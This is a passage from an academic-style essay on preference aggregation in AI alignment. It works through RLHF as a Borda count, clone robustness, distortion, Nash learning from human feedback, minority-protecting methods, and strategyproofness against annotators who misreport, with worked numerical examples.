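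Pitis objects that the bargain wastes information when the agent knows more than its principals. Suppose the robot has good reason to think red and green are equally likely. By its estimate, the bet on the cake is worth 15 each to Alice and Bob, while splitting the cake is worth 20 each. The robot would still have to carry out the bet, even though it expects both of them to do worse. In this example, the bet produces less total value whatever the true probability is, because one person gets 30 and the other 0, while two halves are worth 40 in total. Alice and Bob agree to the bet only because each thinks the other is mistaken.

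Pitis would rather evaluate everyone's utility with the same probabilities, for instance the agent's own. This restores Harsanyi's fixed weights and protects Ben from his bad forecast, but both principals would have to trust the agent's beliefs over their own, and they may refuse. Critch and Russell consider nations that could each build a powerful AI system alone, and they fear an arms race if a shared system looks unattractive in advance. Between such parties, a wasteful bet may be better than no agreement. With the microscope scheduler, however, Ana can't go elsewhere, so no bet is needed to persuade her to take part. The designer would do better there to use the best available forecast for everyone and keep the weights fixed.

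## Rewards learned from many people's comparisons

A designer who knows everyone's utilities can choose a rule for combining them, but developers of language models usually don't have this information. They rely on RLHF, which fits one reward function to many people's judgements and treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared opinion. If the annotators actually want different things, fitting the reward function in effect combines their preferences by a voting rule, and the developer may not know which one.

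### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has three steps.

1. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. The developer repeats this with many prompts and annotators.
2. The developer fits a reward function r, usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a number. She assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that someone prefers response y to response z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%.
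3. She trains the model to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL penalty for departing from the starting model.

In the second step, training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which adds up over all comparisons

log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the winner's score is 1 higher than the loser's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower. If there are only two responses and 60% of people prefer the first, the loss is lowest when the first response's score is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the second's. With more responses, a single set of scores has to fit every pair.

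The third step has a simple solution if the model can give each response any probability:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

When β is small, small differences in score therefore produce large differences in behaviour. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward function. Under the same idealised conditions, it yields the same policy.

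### A hidden Borda count

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to lend her brother £5,000. Response A tells her not to. Response B gives the arguments and leans towards no. Response C gives the arguments but makes no recommendation. Five annotators compare every pair and answer honestly. Three like direct advice and rank the responses A, B, C. The other two dislike being told what to do and rank them B, C, A.

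A beats both B and C by three votes to two. A response that beats every rival by a majority is called a Condorcet winner. The Borda count instead gives a response 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each last place.

| Response | Borda count | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 | 0 |
| B | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 | 0.31 |
| C | 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 | −1.24 |

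The last column shows the scores that minimise the loss, with A's set to 0 because the loss depends only on the differences between scores. B gets the highest reward. The fitted scores predict that 58% of people prefer B to A, although only 40% of the annotators did.

This is an instance of a general theorem. Let p(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. As r(y) changes, the slope of the loss is proportional to the sum, over all rivals z, of

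σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)

At the minimum the slope is zero, so each response's predicted shares add up to the same total as its actual shares. The actual total is the response's Borda count divided by the number of annotators. For B, it is 7/5 = 1.4, and the fitted scores predict 0.58 + 0.82 = 1.40. If each response also counts as tying with itself, the predicted total is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

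*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the identity behind this proof to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results and credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the theorem for RLHF. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, unrestricted score for each response. Rival responses that appear in more of the comparisons count for more in the Borda score.

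If the chatbot starts by giving each response a probability of one third, training with β = 1 raises B's probability to 51% and A's to 38%. With β = 0.1, B's probability rises to about 95%.

There is a good case for choosing B. None of the five people ranks it last, whereas two rank A last. If everyone gets a utility of 2 from their first choice, 1 from their second and 0 from their last, B has an average utility of 1.4 and A has 1.2. The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable, which is a sensible aim for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer.

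However, the rule can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. The evenly spaced utilities are an assumption, and if the three who prefer A cared about it much more than the others cared about avoiding it, A would have the higher average utility. The result also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two and gets the higher reward.

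Developers can also change the voting rule without meaning to, through a step that looks like data cleaning. Many of them replace the annotators' split on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the reward. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win and so puts A first.

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose making this choice explicit with a separate loss for each voting rule. One loss imitates Copeland's rule, and another imitates Kemeny's, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons. The Copeland-style loss needs an added penalty on large score gaps to keep the scores from growing without limit, and the main consistency theorem for it covers only one pair at a time. They tested on synthetic data, so it is unclear how well the losses would work for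 a large model.

### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer in several ways. Suppose the chatbot produces three paraphrases of A, and annotators are evenly split between any two versions of it. Each version of A wins half its comparisons with the other three versions and 60% of those with B and C, for a total of 3 × 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.7. B wins 40% of its comparisons with each of the four versions and all of those with C, for a total of 4 × 0.4 + 1 = 2.6. A now gets a higher reward than B, although nobody's opinion has changed.

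Procaccia and colleagues study this problem in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). They call a fitting method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one has little effect on the existing responses' rewards, and the two similar responses receive nearly equal rewards. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit is not robust in this sense.

Their remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other candidate. If the four versions of A together cover a third of that space, and B and C cover a third each, each version of A gets a weight of one twelfth. Counting A against itself as a tie, A's weighted win rate is then (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57. B's is (0.4 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.63, which puts B ahead again, as it was before the paraphrases were added.

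The remedy spares the developer from finding and deleting duplicates, but it requires her to choose a measure of how similar two responses are. "Take the tablets with food" and "Don't take the tablets with food" use almost the same words, and a poor measure might treat them as duplicates. The guarantee assumes that people's preferences change only gradually as responses become less similar by the chosen measure, which would be false in that case.

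### Reversing a unanimous preference

An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, so it never ranks a response below one that every annotator considers worse. A reward function used in practice can't fit a separate score for each response, because it must also score responses that nobody has compared. It calculates scores from features of the text, and this restriction can reverse a unanimous preference.

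*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear rewards, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. The construction uses six responses, each with two features. In the version below, the features are detail and warmth, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 |
| Long, slightly trimmed | 1.9 | 1 |
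| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Medium, slightly trimmed | 0.9 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 |
| Short, slightly trimmed and warmer | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Three fifths of the annotators value detail at 1 and warmth at 3. The rest value detail at −1 and don't care about warmth. Everyone prefers the last response to the plain short one. The first group gains 0.15 from the extra warmth and loses 0.1 from the trimmed detail, and the second group prefers less detail.

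The Bradley–Terry fit over all fifteen pairs gives detail a weight of about 0.22 and warmth about 0.09. The last response then scores −0.1 × 0.22 + 0.05 × 0.09 ≈ −0.02 and the plain short one scores 0, so the reward function ranks the plain one higher even though everyone likes it less. Twelve of the fifteen comparisons are between responses of clearly different lengths, and these largely determine the weights. The two short responses are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order adds little to the loss.

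Averaging the annotators' own weights gives a better linear reward, with 0.2 for detail and 1.8 for warmth. It ranks the two short responses correctly, so the fault lies in how the fitting procedure chooses the weights. Ge and colleagues prove that switching to another convex loss, such as the hinge loss common in machine learning, doesn't help. They also show that no linear rule that uses only the majority's verdict on each pair is guaranteed to respect unanimity.

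Their own rule puts first the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward could rank first without reversing a unanimous preference, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. If the majority verdicts form a ranking that a linear reward can express, the rule returns that ranking. It runs in polynomial time, but it requires the majority's verdict on every pair and information about which pairs are unanimous. Real datasets cover few pairs and often have one judgement for each.

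Later work comes closer to ordinary training. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that suitable weights in the Bradley–Terry loss can restore both properties. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm that violated unanimous and majority verdicts less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit on synthetic and real data. How to run it efficiently with many responses remains an open problem. Real annotators are rarely unanimous, so the theorem matters mainly as a warning that the fitted reward may not preserve even the clearest agreement in the data.

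### Strength of preference

A comparison records which response someone prefers but not by how much. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility this can cost. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that she prefers x to y with probability

σ(η × (u(x) − u(y)))

Here η measures how reliably people pick the response that is better for them. With η = 5, a person picks the better response 62% of the time when their utilities for the two responses differ by 0.1, and 99% of the time when they differ by 1.

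Suppose a fifth of people value response X at 1 and Y at 0, while the rest value X at 0 and Y at 0.1. With η = 5, X wins 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 50% of the comparisons. The two responses look equally good, but X's average utility is 0.2 and Y's is only 0.08. If there are many responses like Y, every pair splits about evenly, and a developer with one comparison per person can't tell which response is X.

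A method's distortion is the highest possible ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that the method may achieve only a fifth of what was possible. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η))

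when there are many responses. This is close to η/2 unless η is small. For the Bradley–Terry policy without a KL penalty, which always picks the Borda winner, distortion is at most the square of this number. It is also at least about η when η is large, so it lies somewhere between η and η², leaving out constant factors.

| | η = 1 | η = 5 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | 1.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
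| Upper bound for unpenalised Bradley–Terry | 1.2 | 6.4 | 25 |

Distortion rises as people become more reliable, because their mistakes are evidence of how strong their preferences are. People make more mistakes when their preference is weak. If nobody ever made a mistake, a slight preference and a strong one would look the same.

The KL penalty can make things much worse. Suppose η = 10 and almost everyone values response X at 0.1, Y at 0 and Z at 1, but two people in ten thousand value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Z beats X and Y nearly every time, but Y beats Z slightly more often than X does, in 0.025% of comparisons rather than 0.022%. If Z appears 100,000 times as often as X or Y in the data, the fit depends almost entirely on comparisons with Z, so Y gets a higher score than X. This does no harm as long as the chatbot can choose Z. But if the starting model almost never writes Z and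 the penalty keeps the chatbot close to that model, the chatbot has to choose between X and Y, and it chooses Y, whose average utility is a five-hundredth of X's.

This example follows a construction by Gölz and colleagues, and in constructions like it, distortion grows exponentially with η. The example is extreme because the comparisons and the starting model cover such different responses. Developers often collect comparisons of responses from the model they are training, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad distortion can be when the compared responses match the starting model's. They also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes between anonymous models. The top model on the leaderboard could be considerably less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

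### Nash learning from human feedback

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator ranks the responses consistently. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To fit these shares, a Bradley–Terry reward would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, each by log 2 ≈ 0.69. No scores can do this, because the score differences around a cycle must add up to 0. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair.

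Dong and colleagues show that making a reward function more detailed may expose more of these cycles. If its features can't distinguish two responses, it has to give them the same score, so it can't reflect people's disagreement about them. Richer features reduce that error but reveal cycles that no score can fit. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

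In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues propose replacing the score for each response with a game between two policies. Each policy writes a response to the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that a person prefers its response to the other policy's. The aim of training is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

In the cycle, a policy that always writes A wins only a third of the time against one that always writes C. The equilibrium policy chooses each response a third of the time and wins exactly half the time against any opponent. Against A, for example, its win rate is (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2.

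The shares need not be equal. Suppose two annotators rank the responses A, B, C, two rank them C, A, B, and one ranks them B, C, A. A beats B by four votes to one, B beats C by three to two, and C beats A by three to two. The equilibrium shares are 20% for A, 20% for B and 60% for C. RLHF without a penalty would always choose A, which has the highest Borda count, even though a majority prefers C to it.

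When there is a Condorcet winner, Nash learning always chooses it, so for the question about the £5,000 loan it gives everyone the direct advice in A. It also achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. The proof uses the bound

p(x, y) − 1/2 ≤ η × (U(x)/4 − ℓ × U(y)), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η

Here U is average utility and p(x, y) is the share of people who prefer x to y. The bound also holds when x and y are policies that choose at random. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. The left-hand side is therefore at least 0, which gives

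U(best)/U(equilibrium) ≤ 1/(4ℓ)

With η = 5, this is 2.5. The proof for the Borda count uses the bound twice, so its guarantee is the square of this number. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning keeps its guarantee with a KL penalty when it is compared with the best policy that stays equally close to the starting model.

Training is harder than with a fixed reward, because the opponent keeps changing. Munos and colleagues trained the model against a mixture of its current and initial versions, and tested this method on summarising text. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that simple self-play, in which the model competes against itself, may be unstable, and uses a more gradual update to stabilise it. The developer also has no reward function to inspect or reuse, and users may get different answers to the same question.

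Nash learning still lets a bare majority determine which response is chosen. As Kim, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), if 51% of people prefer one of two responses, both RLHF and Nash learning always choose it, leaving aside the KL penalty. If two people in every hundred then switch their preference to the other response, both methods always choose that one instead.

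### Giving minorities a share

Several methods try to protect minorities. The table applies some of them to the five annotators and the loan, assuming no KL penalty and utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for first, second and last place.

| Method | Policy | Average for the three | Average for the two | Average for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Nash learning | A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
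| MaxMin-RLHF | A 1/3, B 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Proportional shares | A 60%, B 40% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.28 |

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed **MaxMin-RLHF**, which fits a reward for each group of annotators and applies the maximin rule to the groups' expected rewards. Here that means mixing A and B so that each group's expected reward is 1.33.

The result would be the same if the second group were one annotator in a hundred, because the rule ignores group size. This protects small minorities, but a handful of people with unusual tastes could lower the quality of everyone else's answers. Like any use of maximin, the method needs a common scale, and its results also depend on how the developer groups people. Kim and colleagues object that such methods generally assume the groups are known, while real data often don't identify them.

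**Ensembles of rewards** do not require assigning annotators to groups. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a method by Halpern and colleagues (2025) that fits a small set of weighted reward functions, so that the total weight of the functions scoring one response above another matches the share of people who prefer it. For the five annotators, a function with weight 0.6 that ranks the responses A, B, C and one with weight 0.4 that ranks them B, C, A match the annotators' shares in every comparison.

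The developer can then show users several answers, let them choose a reward function that suits them, or pick one at random for each response. Random choice keeps the model's answers varied but satisfies fewer people. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a user gets her favourite response with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, compared with 60% if the model always writes A. Showing several answers avoids this loss but takes more of the user's time.

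Kim and colleagues propose **population-proportional alignment**, which aims to give each response a probability at least roughly in proportion to the share of people who rank it first. They estimate those shares from pooled comparisons, without knowing who made which. Anyone who ranks A first prefers it to every rival, so their share can't exceed A's lowest win rate. For the five annotators, these limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. The limits add up to 100%, as the shares must, so they are the actual shares.

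The comparisons don't always determine the shares. If half of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, they split evenly on every pair. They also split evenly if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Nobody in the first group ranks B first, but half of the second group does. Kim and colleagues' method therefore works with the whole set of shares that fit the data. An ensemble of rewards has the same problem, since either pair of rankings would match the comparisons perfectly.

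Proportional shares also don't reflect second choices. In the loan example, everyone ranks B first or second, but its probability depends only on the two people who rank it first. Kim and colleagues include a setting that moves the policy gradually from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner, and they tested the method on recommendations and language models. Proportional answers seem fair for questions of taste but are harder to defend for medical advice, where a patient shouldn't have a 5% chance of getting the answer that 5% of annotators mistakenly prefer.

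### Asking each person twice

Developers can recover some of the missing information by recording which annotator gave each answer. In the last example, suppose each annotator compares A with B and then B with C. If the rankings are A > B > C and C > B > A, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. If the rankings are B > A > C and C > A > B, everyone who prefers A to B prefers C to B. The totals for each pair are the same in both cases, but the combinations of answers given by individual annotators differ.

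*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports results by two groups of researchers who study linear rewards, in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same features but the weights differ between people. With one comparison per person, no method can distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. A developer who wants to maximise anything more egalitarian than total utility needs to know which population she has. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how common each type of annotator is, and the developer can then apply any welfare function. Asking people to choose the best of three responses gives similar information in a related model, and the time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

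This looks easier than the other remedies, since most annotators already judge many pairs. But the developer has to store linked answers, which reveal more about each person, and fit a more complicated model to them. The results also assume unlimited data from people who fit the model. Collecting linked answers doesn't lower distortion by itself. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound still applies with two or more comparisons per person if the method gives little probability to a response that loses to every other response by a majority, as RLHF and Nash learning do. The developer therefore also needs a method that uses the links.

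With enough linked answers, a developer can fit a reward for each user. Few users make enough comparisons to train a separate model, so these methods usually describe each person with a few numbers, such as weights on a shared set of reward functions, and estimate them from a handful of choices. The three people who want direct advice about the loan can then have A and the other two can have B, so the average utility across all five is 2.

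That is better than any policy in the table, but it works only when one user's answer doesn't affect anyone else. Ana and Ben can each have a chatbot with the tone they prefer, but they can't both have the microscope on Tuesday morning. Personalisation can also narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, so some researchers want to limit it.

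## Parties who misreport to steer the reward

The rules and fitting methods in the previous sections assume that people report truthfully, but someone who knows how an assistant combines reports may do better by giving false ones. The microscope scheduler had to choose between schedules X, Y and Z, worth 10, 6 and 4 to Ana and 1, 3 and 4 to Ben. As an earlier section showed, the sum of their utilities selects X, but tripling Ben's numbers changes the choice to Z. Ben can therefore raise his true utility from 1 to 4 by exaggerating his report in this way.

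The designer could divide each person's numbers by their highest one, so that everyone's maximum is 1. Tripling every number then has no effect.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's scaled utilities | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ben's scaled utilities | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Sum of honest reports | 1.25 | 1.35 | **1.40** |
| Sum if Ana reports 0 for Y and Z | **1.25** | 0.75 | 1 |

If both people report honestly, the assistant now selects Z. But Ana can restore X by reporting 0 for Y and Z, which raises her true utility from 4 to 10, so scaling the reports doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Ben can respond by reporting 0 for X and 1 for both Y and Z, which gives every schedule a sum of 1. If the assistant settles ties at random, this is a Nash equilibrium, because neither person can gain by changing only their own report. The assistant then chooses a schedule at random despite having asked both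 people detailed questions about their preferences.

### Gibbard's theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that no cleverer formula solves this problem in general. His theorem concerns mechanisms, which are rules that turn everyone's actions into an outcome, possibly with the help of chance. A mechanism is straightforward if each person has a strategy that is at least as good as any other, whatever the other people do. The theorem assumes that people may have any preferences over the outcomes, and it leaves aside strategies that are best only for isolated, exceptional preferences. Under these conditions, every straightforward mechanism is a lottery over two types of rule:

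- *duple* rules, which allow only two possible outcomes
- *unilateral* rules, under which one person chooses from a set of lotteries and nobody else has any influence.

The department could satisfy the theorem by ruling out Y and letting a committee vote between X and Z. It could also draw a name and let that person choose, which would be worth 7 to Ana and 2.5 to Ben on average. Nobody has a reason to lie under either procedure, but neither can select Y, the compromise with the highest product of utilities.

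Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem to robots that learn from several people's demonstrations. In a one-principal assistance game, the human and the robot share a payoff, so the human wants the robot to learn it accurately. In a multi-principal assistance game, the robot maximises the total of everyone's rewards, while each human cares only about her own. In the version they analyse, each person demonstrates a trajectory, and the robot then produces one of its own. The rule that turns the demonstrations into the robot's behaviour is a mechanism in Gibbard's sense, so unless it is a lottery over duple and unilateral rules, someone's best demonstration will sometimes depend on what the others demonstrate.

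### Exploiting a robot that averages

Some voting rules are open to manipulation in principle, but working out a successful lie may take too much computation. Fickinger and colleagues show that this offers no protection for a widely used way of learning from demonstrations, called feature matching. The robot assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the hours it spends in each room, and that people maximise it imperfectly. It then fits the weights that make the pooled demonstrations most likely. At the best fit, its expected features equal the average of the demonstrators' features:

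robot's features = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)/N

Suppose Ana and Ben teach a robot how to divide ten hours of cleaning between an office and a workshop, and the robot averages their demonstrations. Ana demonstrates 2 hours in the workshop, and Ben wants the robot to spend 6 there. If he demonstrates 6, the robot spends 4. To make the average 6, he has to demonstrate 2 × 6 − 2 = 10. If Ana had demonstrated 0, he would need to demonstrate 12, which is more than the ten hours available, so he would again demonstrate 10 and the robot would spend 5.

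In general, a demonstrator aims for N times her ideal features minus the sum of the features the others demonstrate, and looks for the possible trajectory that comes closest. This is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, but she must know what the others will demonstrate. The closest trajectory may not give her the highest utility, so Fickinger and colleagues call the solution an approximate best response in an earlier companion study.

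The companion study tried this with two simulated people on a grid of 30 cells. One of them valued three features at 0.9, 1 and 0. Her honest demonstration was also her best one when the other person cared only about the first feature, but she did better by demonstrating a different trajectory when the other person cared only about the third.

### Demonstrations with consequences

People who teach a robot by doing real work also get something from the work itself. Fickinger and colleagues therefore add a term to each person's objective:

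β × (value of her own demonstration) + (expected value of the robot's behaviour)

A larger β means the demonstration matters more to her relative to what the robot does later. Fickinger and colleagues call the setting "collegial" when people obtain enough of the reward through their own actions. If all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, she loses at least β by giving a demonstration that falls short of her best, and she can gain at most M from the robot's behaviour. They conclude that every mechanism is straightforward if β > M. For rewards that are not whole numbers, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ here is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best.

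This argument holds for one-step tasks. But M is the highest reward per step, so over ten steps the robot's behaviour could be worth up to 10M to her, and the same reasoning would require β > 10M. The second condition also becomes very hard to meet when someone has two nearly equal favourites.

A smaller β still helps. Suppose three people vote on options A, B and C, the option with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties. One voter has utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for A, B and C. Of the other two, one votes for B and one for C. If she votes honestly for A, all three options tie and her expected utility is 1/3. If she votes for B, it wins and she gets 0.4, a gain of about 0.07. Now suppose that β = 1, so that she also gets the option she votes for once, on top of the result of the vote. Voting for B then lowers this extra utility by 0.1, which is more than she gains, so she does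 better to be honest. If her utilities were 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, she would gain 0.12 by lying and lose only 0.05, so she would still lie.

Fickinger and colleagues consider all the utility functions a voter could have in this example whose utilities sum to 1. The share of these functions for which manipulation can benefit the voter falls from 1/3 when β = 0 to 1/9 when β = 1. (The companion study reports a fall of 1/9, but the geometry of the example supports shares of 1/3 and 1/9, a fall of 2/9.) In their grid experiment, the strategic demonstrator became honest once β exceeded 100, and total welfare then rose significantly.

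The companion study works out the same idea for a bandit problem, in which people choose among several actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each person knows what every arm is worth to her, and the robot sees only which arm she pulls. After everyone has had T turns, the robot pulls one arm for the whole group. Suppose someone's best arm is worth R and her next best is worth Δ less. If

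T > R/((1 − q)Δ)

then any strategy that picks her best arm in less than a share q of her turns is worse than an honest one, whatever the others do. With R = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and q = 0.9, she needs more than 50 turns. The robot can allow for occasional lies by counting only the arm each person pulls most often, so q = 1/2 is enough, and here that takes more than 10 turns. It can then choose the arm with the most supporters. This rule has no dictator and allows more than two outcomes. Gibbard's theorem doesn't forbid it, because his mechanisms have no direct payoff from taking part.

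Even honest demonstrations may not reveal which arm has the highest total value. If three arms are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ana and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Ben, the middle arm has the highest total, 0.8, but neither ever pulls it. The companion study proposes that the robot let each person benefit from an arm only the first time she chooses it. People who prefer rewards sooner will then choose the arms in order of preference. The robot gives more points to arms that people choose earlier, and selects among the arms with probabilities that depend on their points. With m arms, the distortion grows no faster than √(m log m).

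These results require demonstrators to bear a large share of the consequences of their own choices. In the bandit problem, each member of the group takes T turns and the robot acts once. Someone who compares two chatbot responses for a few seconds bears almost no consequences from her answer, while the trained model may answer millions of people. Her β is close to zero, so RLHF needs another solution to misreporting.

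### Annotators who want to influence the model

In the previous section's loan example, three annotators ranked the responses A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. B got the highest reward, with a Borda count of 7 against 6 for A and 2 for C. Suppose the three who like A best falsely report the ranking A, C, B. The counts become 6 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, so A wins. If the other two then report C, B, A, C wins with 7. All five annotators prefer B to C, and B would have won if they had all reported honestly.

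Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study annotators who answer strategically to influence the trained model. They assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that her answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. She can misreport by answering as if she had different weights. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can raise her expected utility by misreporting, whatever the others do.

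In one of their examples, response A has moderate amounts of two features (½, ½), while response B has more of the first and none of the second (¾, 0). Annotator 1 values only the first feature, and annotator 2 only the second. If both report truthfully, A wins with a total utility of 1 against ¾. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, the reported totals become ½ for A and ¾ for B. B then wins, and her true utility rises from ½ to ¾. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF.

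Kleine Buening and colleagues use a case like the following to show that a single liar can make a method that maximises estimated total welfare lose almost all of it. Most annotators get far more from the first of two responses than anyone gets from the second, which is worth a tiny amount to annotator 1 and nothing to anyone else. The second response also contains many emojis, which no one cares about. If annotator 1 claims to love emojis as strongly as the method permits, the second response may win. The others' preferences in the example are individually weak, and together they are no stronger than the strongest preference the method accepts from one person.

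Strategyproof methods can also produce far less welfare than is achievable. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare, even with unlimited data. Suppose each of ten annotators has a favourite response that is worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, and all ten value a further response at 0.99. Choosing that further response gives a total of 9.9, while drawing a name at random and choosing that person's favourite gives a total of 1. Gibbard's theorem also allows a choice between two responses fixed in advance, but with thousands of candidates, the pair is unlikely to include the one that everybody likes. If no one's utility can be negative, drawing a name does guarantee 1/k of the best total, because each person has a 1/k chance of getting her favourite.

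### A median of fitted rewards

Further assumptions can reduce this loss. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a three-step rule called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best fits someone's answers.

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each annotator's answers, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights, considering every value within the margins.
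3. Choose the policy whose value is highest in the worst of these cases.

Suppose three annotators weight brevity at −2, 1 and 3. The average is 0.67 and the median is 1. If the first annotator reports −10, the average falls to −2, but the median stays at 1. She could change the median only by reporting a weight above 1, which would move it further from the −2 she wants.

This works with many features only if the policy can set each feature independently, anywhere between two limits, as Kleine Buening and colleagues assume. The best policy then pushes each feature to one of its limits, and only the sign of that feature's median weight determines which. An annotator who disagrees with that sign can't change it by exaggerating, and one who agrees has nothing to gain from misreporting. If annotators could report their weights directly, honesty would therefore be exactly optimal.

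With d features and n comparisons per annotator, errors in the fitted weights leave a gain from lying of at most about

κ√(d/n)

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here κ is larger when the annotator's comparisons say little about some of the possible policies. It has to cover every policy that a lie might produce, whereas ordinary guarantees for RLHF require good data only about the best one. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons.

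The welfare loss relative to the best policy is at most about √(d/k) + κ*·k√(d/n), where κ* measures how well the data cover the best policy. The first term comes from replacing the average with the median and shrinks as the number of annotators, k, grows. The second comes from errors in the fitted weights. With ten times as many annotators, each must answer a hundred times as many questions, n, to keep the second term the same.

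The first term shrinks only if the median and the average agree in the population. If 60% of people weight a feature at −1 and 40% weight it at 2, the average is 0.2 and the median is −1, however many annotators there are. The rule would then minimise a feature that has a positive value on average. The assumption that features are independent is also hard to satisfy for a chatbot, since a response can't be both as short and as detailed as possible.

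### Drawing a name, or voting on each question

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask how to combine people's preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of features. The model faces a known distribution of questions, each a choice between two options. They define its *impact* as the average amount of each feature that its choices deliver, compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by her weight for that feature. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat faces, so maximising total welfare is a linear optimisation problem.

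In a random dictatorship, the designer fixes each person's probability in advance, draws a name, and lets the model act as that person would want. A person's report matters only if their name is drawn, and in that case reporting honestly serves them best. The designer can draw a new name for each question without changing anyone's expected welfare. She can also train a single model that chooses between options at random and gives everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery, exactly or as closely as she likes. If three of five people want direct advice and everyone has an equal chance of being drawn, that model gives direct advice 60% of the time.

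Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a broader family of rules is also strategyproof. These rules settle each question by a separate vote, in which voting for an option never makes that option less likely. Majority voting is one example. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule them out because each question has only two options. A false vote on one question can't help on another because people's utilities add up across questions. Both rules also give everyone the best possible model when all of them have the same preferences.

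These votes ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose nine people prefer option A by 1 unit each, and one person prefers B by 10. Compared with tossing a coin, always choosing B raises total welfare by 0.5. Drawing a name selects A nine times in ten, which lowers the total by 0.4 on average. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a random dictatorship can't guarantee any positive share of the best achievable welfare. The 1/k guarantee in the previous example doesn't apply because they measure welfare relative to choosing an option at random, so a person's welfare can be negative.

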